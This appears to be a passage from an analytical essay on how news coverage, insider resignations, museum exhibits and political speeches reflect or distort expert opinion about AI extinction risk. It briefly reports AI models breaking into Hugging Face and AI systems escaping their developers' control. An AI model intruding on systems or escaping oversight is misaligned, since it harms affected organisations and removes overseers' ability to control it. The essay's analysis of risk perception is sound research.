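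A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), analysed 12,385 articles describing harms across six countries, 7,893 of them from the United States. It used different categories from the first study and counted extinction under failures and limitations of AI systems, not separately. About a fifth of the American articles fell into that category. Within it, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity or escape human control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break.

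| Risk, in US outlets | Right-leaning | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use and misuse | 43.1% | 36.2% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 36.1% | 24.9% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 25.7% | 36.7% |

Outlets may cover different stories even where the percentages are similar. On misuse, right-leaning outlets reported that governments might make AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets reported that AI might promote far-right conspiracy theories.

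Reporters at all these outlets could have called the same researchers, so the differences between outlets come mostly from editors and audiences. Someone who reads only one newspaper will pick up its editors' priorities along with the experts' views.

Coverage also varies by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about harms and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Local politics probably explains more of this gap than any disagreement between the two countries' computer scientists.

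### Does the press exaggerate how worried researchers are?

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL contrast the 3% of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry with "the prominence given to these risks in media and policy". One of them writes in a summary for Responsible AI UK that headlines have been full of apocalyptic warnings for years. But the team surveyed researchers and didn't measure coverage. The survey took place in mid-2024, within the period that Allaham and colleagues studied, so the two studies can be compared.

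The 7% of articles and 3% of researchers are not directly comparable, because an article can list many harms while each researcher was asked for one worry. GPT-4o found 47,731 harms in the 16,312 articles, or about three each. If each article that raised existential risk did so once, existential risk made up about 2.5% of all the harms the press reported. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since some articles must have described several existential harms. Among researchers, the share is between 3.4% and about 12%, depending on whether answers about control and other advanced-AI fears count. By this measure, extinction did not make up a larger share of the harms in the press than of researchers' worries.

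The UCL team may still be right about prominence. A count gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a sentence at the bottom of a business story, though readers give the interview more. Coverage can also be vivid without being frequent. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers studied compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. The UCL team's complaint that a few powerful voices dominate the debate also fits the Reuters Institute's figures well.

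In an experiment at the University of Zurich, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as alert to problems that already exist. So coverage of extinction, even where it is excessive, probably doesn't crowd out concern about present harms, as some critics fear it does. The experiment measured the public's own concerns, so it offers little evidence about what people think experts believe.

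All these counts stop in October 2024. Extinction must have had a much larger share of news coverage in September 2026, when a young researcher's resignation was the top story.

### Three resignations

In just over two years, three researchers resigned from leading AI companies and posted warnings on X. Lichtenberg compared the size of their audiences.

| Who resigned | When | What they warned | Views |
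|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Audience size did not reflect expertise. Leike had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, and Sharma had led a safety research team. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

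Lichtenberg overstates a little in calling Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike complained about one company's priorities, while Coxon accused two companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and made a claim about how many of the people doing so were afraid. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports a further point, that Anthropic was racing because it believed itself the only responsible laboratory. Sharma's letter was about several crises, not only AI. Coxon's post was the bluntest of the three, which may explain part of the difference, but surely not a factor of a hundred.

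A change in expert opinion can't explain the increase in coverage either. About half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey already gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance, so that share could at most double.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. In May 2024 hardly anyone was tracking opposition to them. Polls first showed a majority against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People already angry with AI companies had a reason to share a post by someone who had resigned from one.

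This is plausible, but three posts can't establish it, because much else changed between February and September. In June Anthropic published its essay on AI that builds itself. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and more than a thousand company staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Those events may have worried experts as well as the public. If so, part of the rise in attention reflects expert opinion, but the number of views isn't enough to work out how much.

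Lichtenberg also offers an explanation he calls less comfortable, the availability cascade, an idea from Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. An availability cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Something as trivial as which account shared a post first may set it off.

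Lichtenberg puts the post's views at "over 100 million accounts", but X can count the same person more than once, and many of those who saw the post must have disagreed with it or scrolled past. The poll reported a week later in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is a far better measure of what Americans thought, because pollsters choose whom they ask. Neither the view count nor the poll measures what experts think.

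### Are researchers more afraid in private?

In one follow-up post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. If he is right, their public statements understate their worry, which is a mild form of preference falsification.

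Several people backed Coxon within three days. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by nine insiders, including his. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed Coxon's claim and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there thought they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less definite, saying he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction.

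These posts are better evidence than the view count. Some came from current employees, who were agreeing with a man who had just accused their employer of recklessness. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the fear wasn't marketing. He hadn't given them up, as Zeteo suggested, but an employee who thought the danger was nonsense would have had little reason to join in.

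The posts Zeteo collected are still weak evidence of what researchers in general think. They came from nine people, while at least 14,300 work at the big laboratories. Zeteo was looking for warnings, so it would have left out anyone who replied that Coxon was wrong. The posts also weren't independent, since Hubinger was replying to Coxon and Wolfe to Hubinger. Most of the people quoted work on safety or in related areas, and Turner said that preventing such a disaster had been his job.

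Their claims about their colleagues' views deserve even less weight. The survey of natural language processing researchers showed that people in the field can be badly wrong about one another's opinions, and safety researchers probably talk mostly with other safety researchers. "Could" can also mean a 2% chance or a 60% one. Coxon's claim adds a date and a report of real fear to what the surveys had already shown, but it doesn't conflict with a median of 5%.

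The science writer Philip Ball would discount insiders' views almost entirely. His article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Another, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as something the industry has imposed. Ball's claim about predictions is hard to reconcile with Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, in which company leaders were only slightly wrong. Ball could still be right that insiders are poor judges of whether AI will kill everyone, but they are the best source on what they themselves believe.

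An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies would settle most of this. If Coxon is right, staff would express much more worry in the survey than those companies' researchers express to reporters.

### Climate change and false balance

Coverage of climate change made experts look less worried than they were, whereas critics of AI coverage complain that it makes experts look too worried. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined how a random sample of articles on global warming treated the human contribution. The articles appeared in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal between 1988 and 2002.

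| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes | 53% |
| Mentioned both but stressed the human contribution | 35% |
| Mainly expressed doubt about a human contribution | 6% |
| Presented only the human contribution | 6% |

The Boykoffs called this "bias by balance." It is now usually called false balance, which means giving two sides equal space when most experts agree with one of them. Reporters weren't necessarily trying to mislead anyone. Quoting both sides is a professional habit that protects reporters from charges of partisanship and saves non-specialists from having to judge who is right. Companies and think tanks that wanted newspapers to cast doubt could exploit the habit by supplying someone to quote.

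A 2021 study by Lucy McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and colleagues examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. About 90% represented the human contribution to climate change accurately, though several conservative papers did significantly worse, including Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*. The 2004 study covered different newspapers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large to be an accident of sampling. Someone who judged scientific opinion by newspaper coverage would have thought that climatologists had changed their minds dramatically, but most of the change was in how newspapers reported the science.

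Giving both sides equal space is harder to call false balance on AI, because expert opinion isn't as lopsided. A story about whether extinction deserves attention would give skeptics too much weight if it quoted one person who worries about extinction and one who dismisses it, since 77% of Field's sample thought that researchers should be concerned. But an even split is about right on whether the chance of extinction is at least 5%. The more common problem is probably the choice of guests. A television debate between Yudkowsky, who expects extinction, and LeCun, who dismisses it, leaves out the typical researcher, who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but possible.

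### Genetically modified food

The public was more worried about genetically modified food than scientists were, according to two surveys the Pew Research Center published in 2015. One was of American adults, and the other was of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general scientific society.

| Statement | AAAS members | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
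| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87% | 50% |

The public was less worried than scientists about the climate and more worried about food. The scientists were AAAS members from every branch of science, so most weren't specialists in either subject, but expert reviews of the evidence on food safety support their view.

Many people also didn't know what scientists thought. In a Pew survey the following year, only 14% of Americans said almost all scientists agreed that such food was safe.

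The press didn't necessarily cause the gap between scientists' and the public's views. Shoppers also heard from campaigners, saw "GMO-free" labels and may have disliked the idea of altered food. Mark Lynas and two colleagues checked articles about genetically modified crops published in 2019 and 2020, and found that about 9% contained misinformation, nearly all of it unfavourable to the crops. They worked for an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, so they may have been more likely to notice mistakes that made the crops look bad. Even if their figure is right, 9% is too small a share to account for a gap of 51 points. But where the press did mislead, it made the food look more dangerous than most scientists thought it was.

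Newspapers exaggerated the danger of genetically modified food but not of climate change, perhaps because different people wanted to be quoted. Fossil-fuel companies and their allies had a reason to cast doubt on the danger, while campaigners against modified crops had a reason to raise alarm. The AI industry does both, sometimes through the same company in the same week, so a story's source is a poor guide to whether it is likely to exaggerate or play down the risk.

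## What does a museum exhibit show?

Far fewer people visit an exhibit about AI than read news about it, but Americans trust museums more than newspapers. If a museum treats AI catastrophe as a serious subject, visitors could therefore see this as good evidence that scientists take it seriously too.

### The Misalignment Museum

The Misalignment Museum opened in a small corner building in San Francisco's Mission District in early March 2023, a few weeks before the pause letter. Its exhibits imagined that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, had killed most of humanity, realised this was wrong and set up the museum as a memorial. A caption visible from the street read "Sorry for killing most of humanity".

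Most of the exhibits were works of art. Mission Local, a neighbourhood news site, described a sculpture of two people embracing, made from about 15,000 paper clips. The sculpture refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and ends up turning people into them. Mechanical hands typed stories from inside Spam cans, and visitors could kneel before a chatbot that answered in the voice of God. Some of the jokes needed explaining, such as a bathtub full of pasta that alluded to the acronym PASTA, used in a 2021 blog post about AI that automates science.

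Audrey Kim, who had worked at Google and the self-driving car company Cruise, curated the show in four months. An anonymous donor paid for it, and the venture firm Factorial Funds committed $250,000 on opening day. Kim hoped to raise $2.5 million by 1 May, when the show was due to close, and move it to a permanent home.

Kim thought disaster was less certain than the caption implied. In a CNBC report carried by NBC New York, she said it was "highly unlikely" that AI would turn her atoms into paper clips, but that she saw many other potentially destructive outcomes. She also said she didn't want to dictate an opinion. But some of the works celebrated "heroes" who had warned about AI early, and the museum wrote on its website, as quoted by Blooloop, that it hoped to inspire an "appropriate regulatory environment". An artist's statement credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with developing and popularising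 the ideas behind the show. The reports of the opening mention artists, donors and technology workers, but no panel of scientists.

A story by the French news agency AFP, published on SpaceDaily, introduced the show as "a museum in San Francisco" that had imagined a memorial to humanity's demise, then called it a temporary show a few lines later. Euronews' *'Sorry for killing most of humanity'* also called it an exhibition and an installation. People who read either article would have understood what kind of place it was, but those who saw only the name might have imagined an established institution that had weighed the evidence. The word "museum" doesn't imply this, since attractions such as the Museum of Ice Cream, which San Francisco had a few years earlier, also use it.

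The museum reopened in September 2023 on the plaza outside a basketball arena, after a fundraiser where the musician Grimes played a DJ set, according to Chase Center's *Thrive City Announces Misalignment Museum Grand Opening* (2023). The organisers' listing that autumn, in Funcheap's *SF’s AI-Themed “Misalignment Museum” Opening at Thrive City*, called it an "art installation". Chase Center's *Misalignment Museum* (2025) called it a "nonprofit cultural institution" when it hosted a weekend of video games for families in February 2025.

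The museum was good evidence that people had heard of the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe and could voice it without ridicule, but it was almost no evidence of what experts believed. One curator with one donor could have staged the same exhibit whether 5% or 95% of AI researchers expected a catastrophe, so the exhibit's likelihood ratio between those two cases is close to 1.

### AI in science museums

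Established science museums have much better claims to authority, and their exhibits say very little about catastrophe.

The Exploratorium, a hands-on science museum in San Francisco, ran *Adventures in AI* from June to September 2025. According to Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions*, visitors could try Claude and ChatGPT, see how much clean water a query used, and open filing cabinets of empty folders labelled with data that AI models lack. At the end they could share their hopes and fears. The fears included "machines gone wild", which is the article's only hint of people losing control of AI.

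Anthropic was the presenting sponsor, but museum officials said it had no say in the content. The company has warned publicly that people might lose control of AI, so an exhibit shaped to match its statements would probably have had a section on that danger. But Anthropic may also prefer that visitors enjoy trying its chatbot. In sponsored content from ABC7 News, *Discover the world of artificial intelligence at the Exploratorium's newest exhibition* (2025), Catie Cuan, the museum's artist-in-residence, said that after such hands-on contact "it's very hard to be afraid".

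The Museum of Science in Boston opened *Exploring AI* in September 2022. The museum's president said that "partners and leaders at the edge of AI development" had informed the exhibition. The announcement by the Museum of Science (2022) doesn't list any advisers, but it names organisations whose technology was on display, including the robot maker Boston Dynamics, the Toyota Research Institute and NASA. Visitors learned how a poor choice of training data can produce biased results. The exhibit is now permanent. My Backyard News' description of it, *Boston Science Museum Exploring AI* (April 2026), covers self-driving cars, fraud detection and automated grading, but not loss of control.

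The Boston museum will add five interactive components with a grant from IMLS, the federal agency that supports museums and libraries. The agency is adopting the term "super intelligence" in its own communications, as a presidential order of September 2026 requires. If the term spreads to publicity for exhibits, readers can infer that someone followed the order, but not whether experts expect superintelligence.

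The third exhibit, *Artificial Intelligence: Your Mind & The Machine*, has toured American museums since 2019. HP Newquist, who writes about the history of AI, created it through his company, the Relayer Group. Before its premiere, Newquist told the Orlando Science Center that AI was "still math" and that the evil "Terminator" was a myth because AI was "right now" neither that nor a friendly robot. He has since sounded more worried. In East Idaho News' *New Museum of Idaho exhibit highlights history and evolution of AI*, he spoke of "peril" and wanted guardrails because companies wouldn't regulate themselves. The exhibit uses *Frankenstein* and the 1927 film *Metropolis* to show how badly technology can go wrong. Cranbrook Institute of Science's *Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the exhibit's current run in Michigan, mentions the "possibilities and limits" of AI but not extinction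 or loss of control.

| Exhibit | Who shaped it | Who supported it | Does loss of control or extinction appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment Museum | A curator and artists | An anonymous donor and a venture firm | It is the premise |
| *Adventures in AI* | Museum staff and an artist-in-residence | Anthropic | Only among visitors' own fears |
| *Exploring AI* | Museum staff and unnamed "partners and leaders" | Technology firms and NASA supplied displays; a federal grant will pay for the update | Not in published descriptions |
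| *Your Mind & The Machine* | HP Newquist's company | In Seattle, Boeing, a credit union and a museum fund | Not in published descriptions, apart from the old stories |

The published accounts of these four exhibits don't name a scientific panel. Some other shows name their advisers. *AI more than human* (Barbican Immersive, 2024), the brochure for a touring exhibition of art and technology, lists the show's guest curators and specialist advisers, so an outsider could at least look them up.

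Art museums have different aims. The New Museum in New York reopened in 2026 with *New Humans*, a show of about 700 works that filled the building. In *Me robot, you humane?*, Ginsberg (2026) found more excitement than fear in the exhibition and no preference for any one vision of the future. That is a reasonable way to choose art, but a visitor can't treat each work as an opinion about what is likely.

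### Do exhibits match expert opinion?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI exhibits with surveys of AI researchers. The closest work is by Alisa Maksimova, who analysed nine AI exhibitions that German museums held in 2022 and 2023 and interviewed their curators. The curators tried to counter hype by pointing out risks and to make AI less intimidating by showing its mundane uses, according to *Changing attitudes towards AI in museums*, a page from CAIS, the German research institute behind the project. This research covers what the curators wanted to achieve, not whether their exhibits reflected what researchers think.

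In the UCL survey, researchers named bias as their greatest worry about as often as alignment and control. The Boston and San Francisco science museums both covered bias, but loss of control seems to have been missing from both, apart from visitors' own comments. By this rough comparison, researchers' worries don't explain the difference in coverage.

A more likely reason for exhibits to focus on bias is that it suits a hands-on display. Visitors can compare two sets of training pictures and see why one gives worse results, but designers would have to make up the events in an interactive display about a future loss of control of AI. News editors favour frightening stories and science museums favour things visitors can try, and neither preference depends on how many experts are worried.

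### Why people trust museums

The American Alliance of Museums' *Tracking Trust in Museums* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 2,045 American adults rated sources of information from 0 (not at all trustworthy) to 10 (very trustworthy).

| Source | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Friends and family; public libraries | 7.4 |
| Museums | 7.3 |
| Researchers and scientists | 6.9 |
| Local news; nonprofit organisations | 5.8 |
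| National news organisations | 5.5 |
| Corporations | 5.0 |
| US government | 4.5 |
| Social media | 4.4 |

The Alliance represents museums and would welcome such a result, but it asked these questions first, before respondents could tell that the survey was about museums. Museums' rating was 6.4 in May 2021, and it has risen among conservatives, moderates and liberals.

Museums scored slightly higher for trust than the scientists whose work many of them present, so some visitors may trust an exhibit's account of the science more than a scientist's. The survey didn't test this, and it didn't ask about AI. Respondents were presumably thinking of places such as the Smithsonian, but a pop-up that calls itself a museum can still benefit from their trust.

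### Why exhibits are weak evidence

Exhibits take a long time to make. Staff at the Exploratorium said that *Adventures in AI* took three years from idea to opening, so they must have conceived it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Boston exhibit opened before ChatGPT, and in March 2026 the museum was still testing prototypes about language models, according to the Museum of Science's *National AI Literacy Day*. Newquist said his team had to check every day what to change in the touring exhibit. Researchers' expectations can shift a great deal within a year, faster than a museum can update a permanent gallery.

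An exhibit also usually reflects the judgment of a few people. Some museums don't make their own exhibits. They can download, print and put up TEO's *AI and Humanity*, a ready-made show about who is really in control. Visitors to several museums could see the same panels and mistake them for each institution's own judgment.

Museums need visitors, too, and popularity says nothing about accuracy. The Smithsonian found this out with an aircraft.

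### The Enola Gay

The Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum planned an exhibition around the Enola Gay, the plane that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, for 1995, fifty years after the end of the Second World War. According to WETA's *How to Exhibit the Enola Gay Was a Decades-Long Struggle* (2025), the museum first held sixteen months of lectures and discussions, where contributors disagreed, sometimes sharply, about the bombing. Curators then wrote a 500-page script in which they asked whether the bombing had been necessary. The scholars advising the museum called the script "careful and professional".

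The museum sent the script in confidence to the Air Force Association, a group of serving and retired Air Force members. The editor of the association's magazine publicly attacked the script as politically correct and too sympathetic to the Japanese. The Smithsonian received about 20,000 letters, mostly complaints, and 81 members of Congress called for the removal of the museum's director, Martin Harwit. The federal government provided 72% of the Smithsonian's budget, and one representative told its head, Michael Heyman, that Congress would withhold money if such controversies continued.

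The curators wrote five drafts. Some of the criticism improved the exhibition by prompting a section on Japanese aggression and the earlier war in the Pacific. Other changes removed the most graphic photographs and objects from the ground in Hiroshima. The final dispute was over how many casualties an invasion of Japan would have caused. People who defended the bombing often said that it had saved as many as a million American lives. According to Lehigh University's *The Enola Gay Controversy*, Harwit told a veterans' organisation in January 1995 that the best evidence pointed to 63,000 casualties. The veterans demanded cancellation, and Heyman scrapped the exhibition three weeks later.

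Heyman blamed the "basic error" of trying to combine historical analysis with a commemoration for veterans (*Statement by I. Michael Heyman*, 1995). He didn't mention the threats to the budget. The replacement exhibit consisted of part of the plane, a little text and a video. It drew four million visitors, a record for a special exhibition at the museum, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Revisionism Gone Wrong*. Visitors could not have learned from it what historians thought about the decision to drop the bomb.

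The first script might not have been a reliable guide to historians' views either. A Washington Post editorial accused the script's supporters of using their inside position to impose a revisionist view. The Organization of American Historians condemned the threats from Congress and the revisions made for non-professional reasons, but its resolution, quoted in *Smithsonian Exhibit of the Enola Gay*, concerned interference with museums and doesn't show how many historians thought the bombing necessary.

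The Smithsonian is under political pressure again. Hyperallergic's *Trust in US Museums Grows Across Party Lines, Survey Finds* reported in August 2026 that President Trump had accused its museums of "extreme political activism" and threatened their funding, and that its head had announced his resignation. A museum that depends on federal money could include or leave out a danger in an AI exhibit for reasons unrelated to researchers' views.

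### A sponsor and a curator

In 2010 the Smithsonian's natural history museum opened a hall on human origins with $15 million from David Koch, who co-owned a large oil and manufacturing business and supported groups that denied climate change. Its main theme is that our ancestors evolved by adapting to a changing climate. Critics such as the physicist Joe Romm said that this made modern warming seem unimportant. ThinkProgress made the same criticism in *Polluter-funded Smithsonian exhibit whitewashes danger of human-caused climate change*.

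Expert opinion on climate change is well measured, so the hall's content can be checked against it. Extinct Monsters' *No, the Hall of Human Origins doesn’t downplay climate change* (2024), a post on a blog about natural history museums, describes a 1,500-square-foot area on the damage that people do to the planet. The hall states repeatedly that human emissions are warming the climate, in line with the consensus among climatologists. The post suggests that critics thought the hall played down warming because they expected that from a hall with Koch's name on it.

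Hyperallergic's *Fact-Checking the Smithsonian's Koch-Funded Climate Change Exhibition* (2015) was more critical. It reported that a panel explained the human causes of warming, but that the exhibition conveyed little urgency and didn't mention remedies. The museum may have changed the display in the nine years between the two visits. The two writers were also judging different things, since an exhibit can state a fact correctly but give it too little emphasis. Hyperallergic couldn't establish that Koch had influenced the content.

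The case against the curator was stronger, and a visitor who worried only about the sponsor would have missed it. The curator, Rick Potts, had argued since 1996 that climate shifts drove human evolution, and he built the hall around that idea. In 2010 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences said that establishing causation would take more evidence. The hall's companion book called the idea a hypothesis, but the hall itself didn't tell visitors that scientists hadn't reached a consensus.

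Koch also helped pay for the museum's fossil hall, which opened in 2019 and clearly attributes global warming to industry. Svobod complained in *New Koch-Funded Fossil Exhibit at the Smithsonian Is Curiously Quiet* that the hall had little about reducing fossil fuel use. Such omissions are hard to interpret, because every exhibit leaves out most of its subject and curators may avoid topics that could upset a donor without being asked to.

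Anthropic's sponsorship of *Adventures in AI* raises the same doubt, though a comparison with the touring show helps a little. The touring show's Seattle sponsors were an aircraft maker and a credit union, and it also seems to leave out loss of control, so Anthropic's money probably isn't why the San Francisco exhibit left it out.

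## How do policymakers read these signals, and what can they use instead?

Politicians see the same letters, company statements and headlines as everyone else, and some have quoted them in speeches and bills. It's usually easy to show that a politician noticed a signal but much harder to show that it changed a policy.

### A speech and a hearing

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023), she attributed the warning to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts. That was accurate, but her listeners couldn't tell whether those hundreds were most of the field or a small part of it.

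She then asked for quick adoption of the AI Act, a global panel on AI like the one for climate change, and voluntary commitments from companies. The sentence about extinction can't have prompted the original proposals for the Act or the panel. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and parliamentary committees had added duties for the makers of large general-purpose models nineteen days before the sentence came out. France and Canada had suggested a climate-style panel for AI in 2018.

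Kayser-Bril thinks the talk of extinction drew officials' attention away from present harms, and adds that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months after the speech. That argument rests on the order of events. Better evidence would be a draft, meeting minutes or an official's account showing that the Commission gave up rules on present harms because extinction seemed more pressing.

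A British example shows that the order of public events can mislead people about what influenced a government. Soon after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the government was looking at the issue very carefully, and a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. But Sunak had met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei six days before the Center's statement appeared, and their joint statement already listed existential threats among the risks. The private meeting may have mattered more than the public list of signatories. All three men also signed the Center's statement, so the two signals came partly from the same people.

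Politicians can also misread a signal that they quote correctly. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, which was the senator's own biggest worry. Altman talked about jobs in reply. He said that the industry could do significant harm to the world only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear.

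### Ten names in a bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. The bill opens with a list of findings, which makes it a rare written record of which signals a legislator considered worth citing.

Sanders lists ten people as "leading experts and industry leaders" who have warned of catastrophe. Nine of them founded or run companies, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the head of Ford. Some of the entries aren't warnings. Jeff Bezos is listed because he reportedly wants to automate Amazon's warehouses, and Mark Zuckerberg because he is building a very large data centre. The tenth person is Geoffrey Hinton, whose "10 to 20 percent" chance that AI wipes out humanity is the only probability of extinction in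 the findings. The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 5%.

A second list names people who have called for regulation or a pause. It includes the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, so several people appear more than once. Musk appears three times, twice individually and once as a signer of the pause letter, and Hinton, Amodei and Hassabis each appear twice. Leading AI researchers also signed the pause letter, but the three signers Sanders names are Musk, Steve Wozniak and a co-founder of Pinterest. None of the findings cites a survey.

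The findings begin with "Congress finds", but so far they are only the view of the bill's sponsor, because the Senate has referred the bill to a committee. Sanders had also sought expert advice in person. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he describes a committee investigation and a public discussion with Hinton. Talking with Hinton is a good way to learn the arguments for worry, but it gives little indication of how many researchers accept them.

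By September Sanders was arguing from different evidence. When he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* based its case on recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control, and on earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous. It mentioned no open letters. This kind of argument is better for a law, because a break-in by AI agents is evidence about AI whether or not most experts are worried.

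Endorsements appeared again when the two lawmakers unveiled the bill three weeks later. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that current employees of AI companies had signed a statement of support. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Like the open letters, these statements don't show how common such views are inside the companies.

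The bill's definition of superintelligence also affects which expert opinions are relevant to it. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The Statement on Superintelligence was about AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is a much higher bar. Signing the Statement therefore doesn't amount to endorsing a ban on the weaker systems.

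### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He was responding to calls for government oversight from Amodei, Altman and Musk, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Trump took such calls as a sign of poor business sense, but an economist might see them as a costly signal and therefore a reason to believe the warnings.

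He also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he has dismissed despite the scientific evidence, as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) notes. Another expert consensus will not persuade a reader who thinks the last one was a fraud. That day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who agreed that there was too much alarm. Nvidia sells the chips that an AI slowdown would make less valuable.

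Trump's tone then changed quickly. On 29 September he announced an accord with AI company leaders that included internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A few days later he created a government task force on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). In an interview reported on 9 November he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them.

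The company leaders' warnings may have persuaded Trump directly, since they had his attention and met him shortly before he set up the task force. But he may instead have been responding to voters, with an election in early November. Four days after his "hoax" posts, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) pointed out that his position was unpopular. In one poll it cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In another, 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. If the warnings reached Trump through voters, his change of tone would not show what he thinks experts believe.

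The change may also be smaller than it looks, since a person can accept guardrails against hacking and still think that the risk of extinction is a hoax. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) gives no reason for the change and reports that the level of safeguards he would accept is unclear. Trump still said the risks were manageable, and he did not want rules that would leave the United States far behind China.

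### How well do politicians read opinion?

Researchers have tested politicians' judgment of public opinion much more than their judgment of expert opinion. Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates, and compared their estimates of their constituents' views with polling. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. On some questions, such as gun control, the average error was more than 20 percentage points. Republicans made the largest errors, probably in part because Republican voters contacted their representatives more often.

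Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) found similar errors among about a hundred senior staff in the US Congress. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information tended to misjudge their constituents more. In an experiment, staff were more likely to treat a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from businesses than from ordinary people. Only a small share of the staff invited took part, so the size of the errors is uncertain.

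Both studies concern voters, not experts. But the suggested explanation, that politicians generalise from the people who contact them, would apply at least as strongly to AI researchers. A senator receives thousands of messages from voters but probably hears from only a few AI researchers, many of whom work for companies with lobbyists.

Simply giving politicians better figures may not help much. Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 American state legislators to look at detailed data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and they were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

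Surveys have asked politicians what they think of AI. Hatz and colleagues questioned local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023 and found a mixture of worry and optimism. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. In a field experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators' offices about AI policy, and found that a story attracted about as much interest as expert information. Nobody seems to have asked legislators what share of AI researchers they think expect a catastrophe. The question would be easy to add to a survey, and the answers could be compared with what researchers say.

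### How the IPCC words agreement

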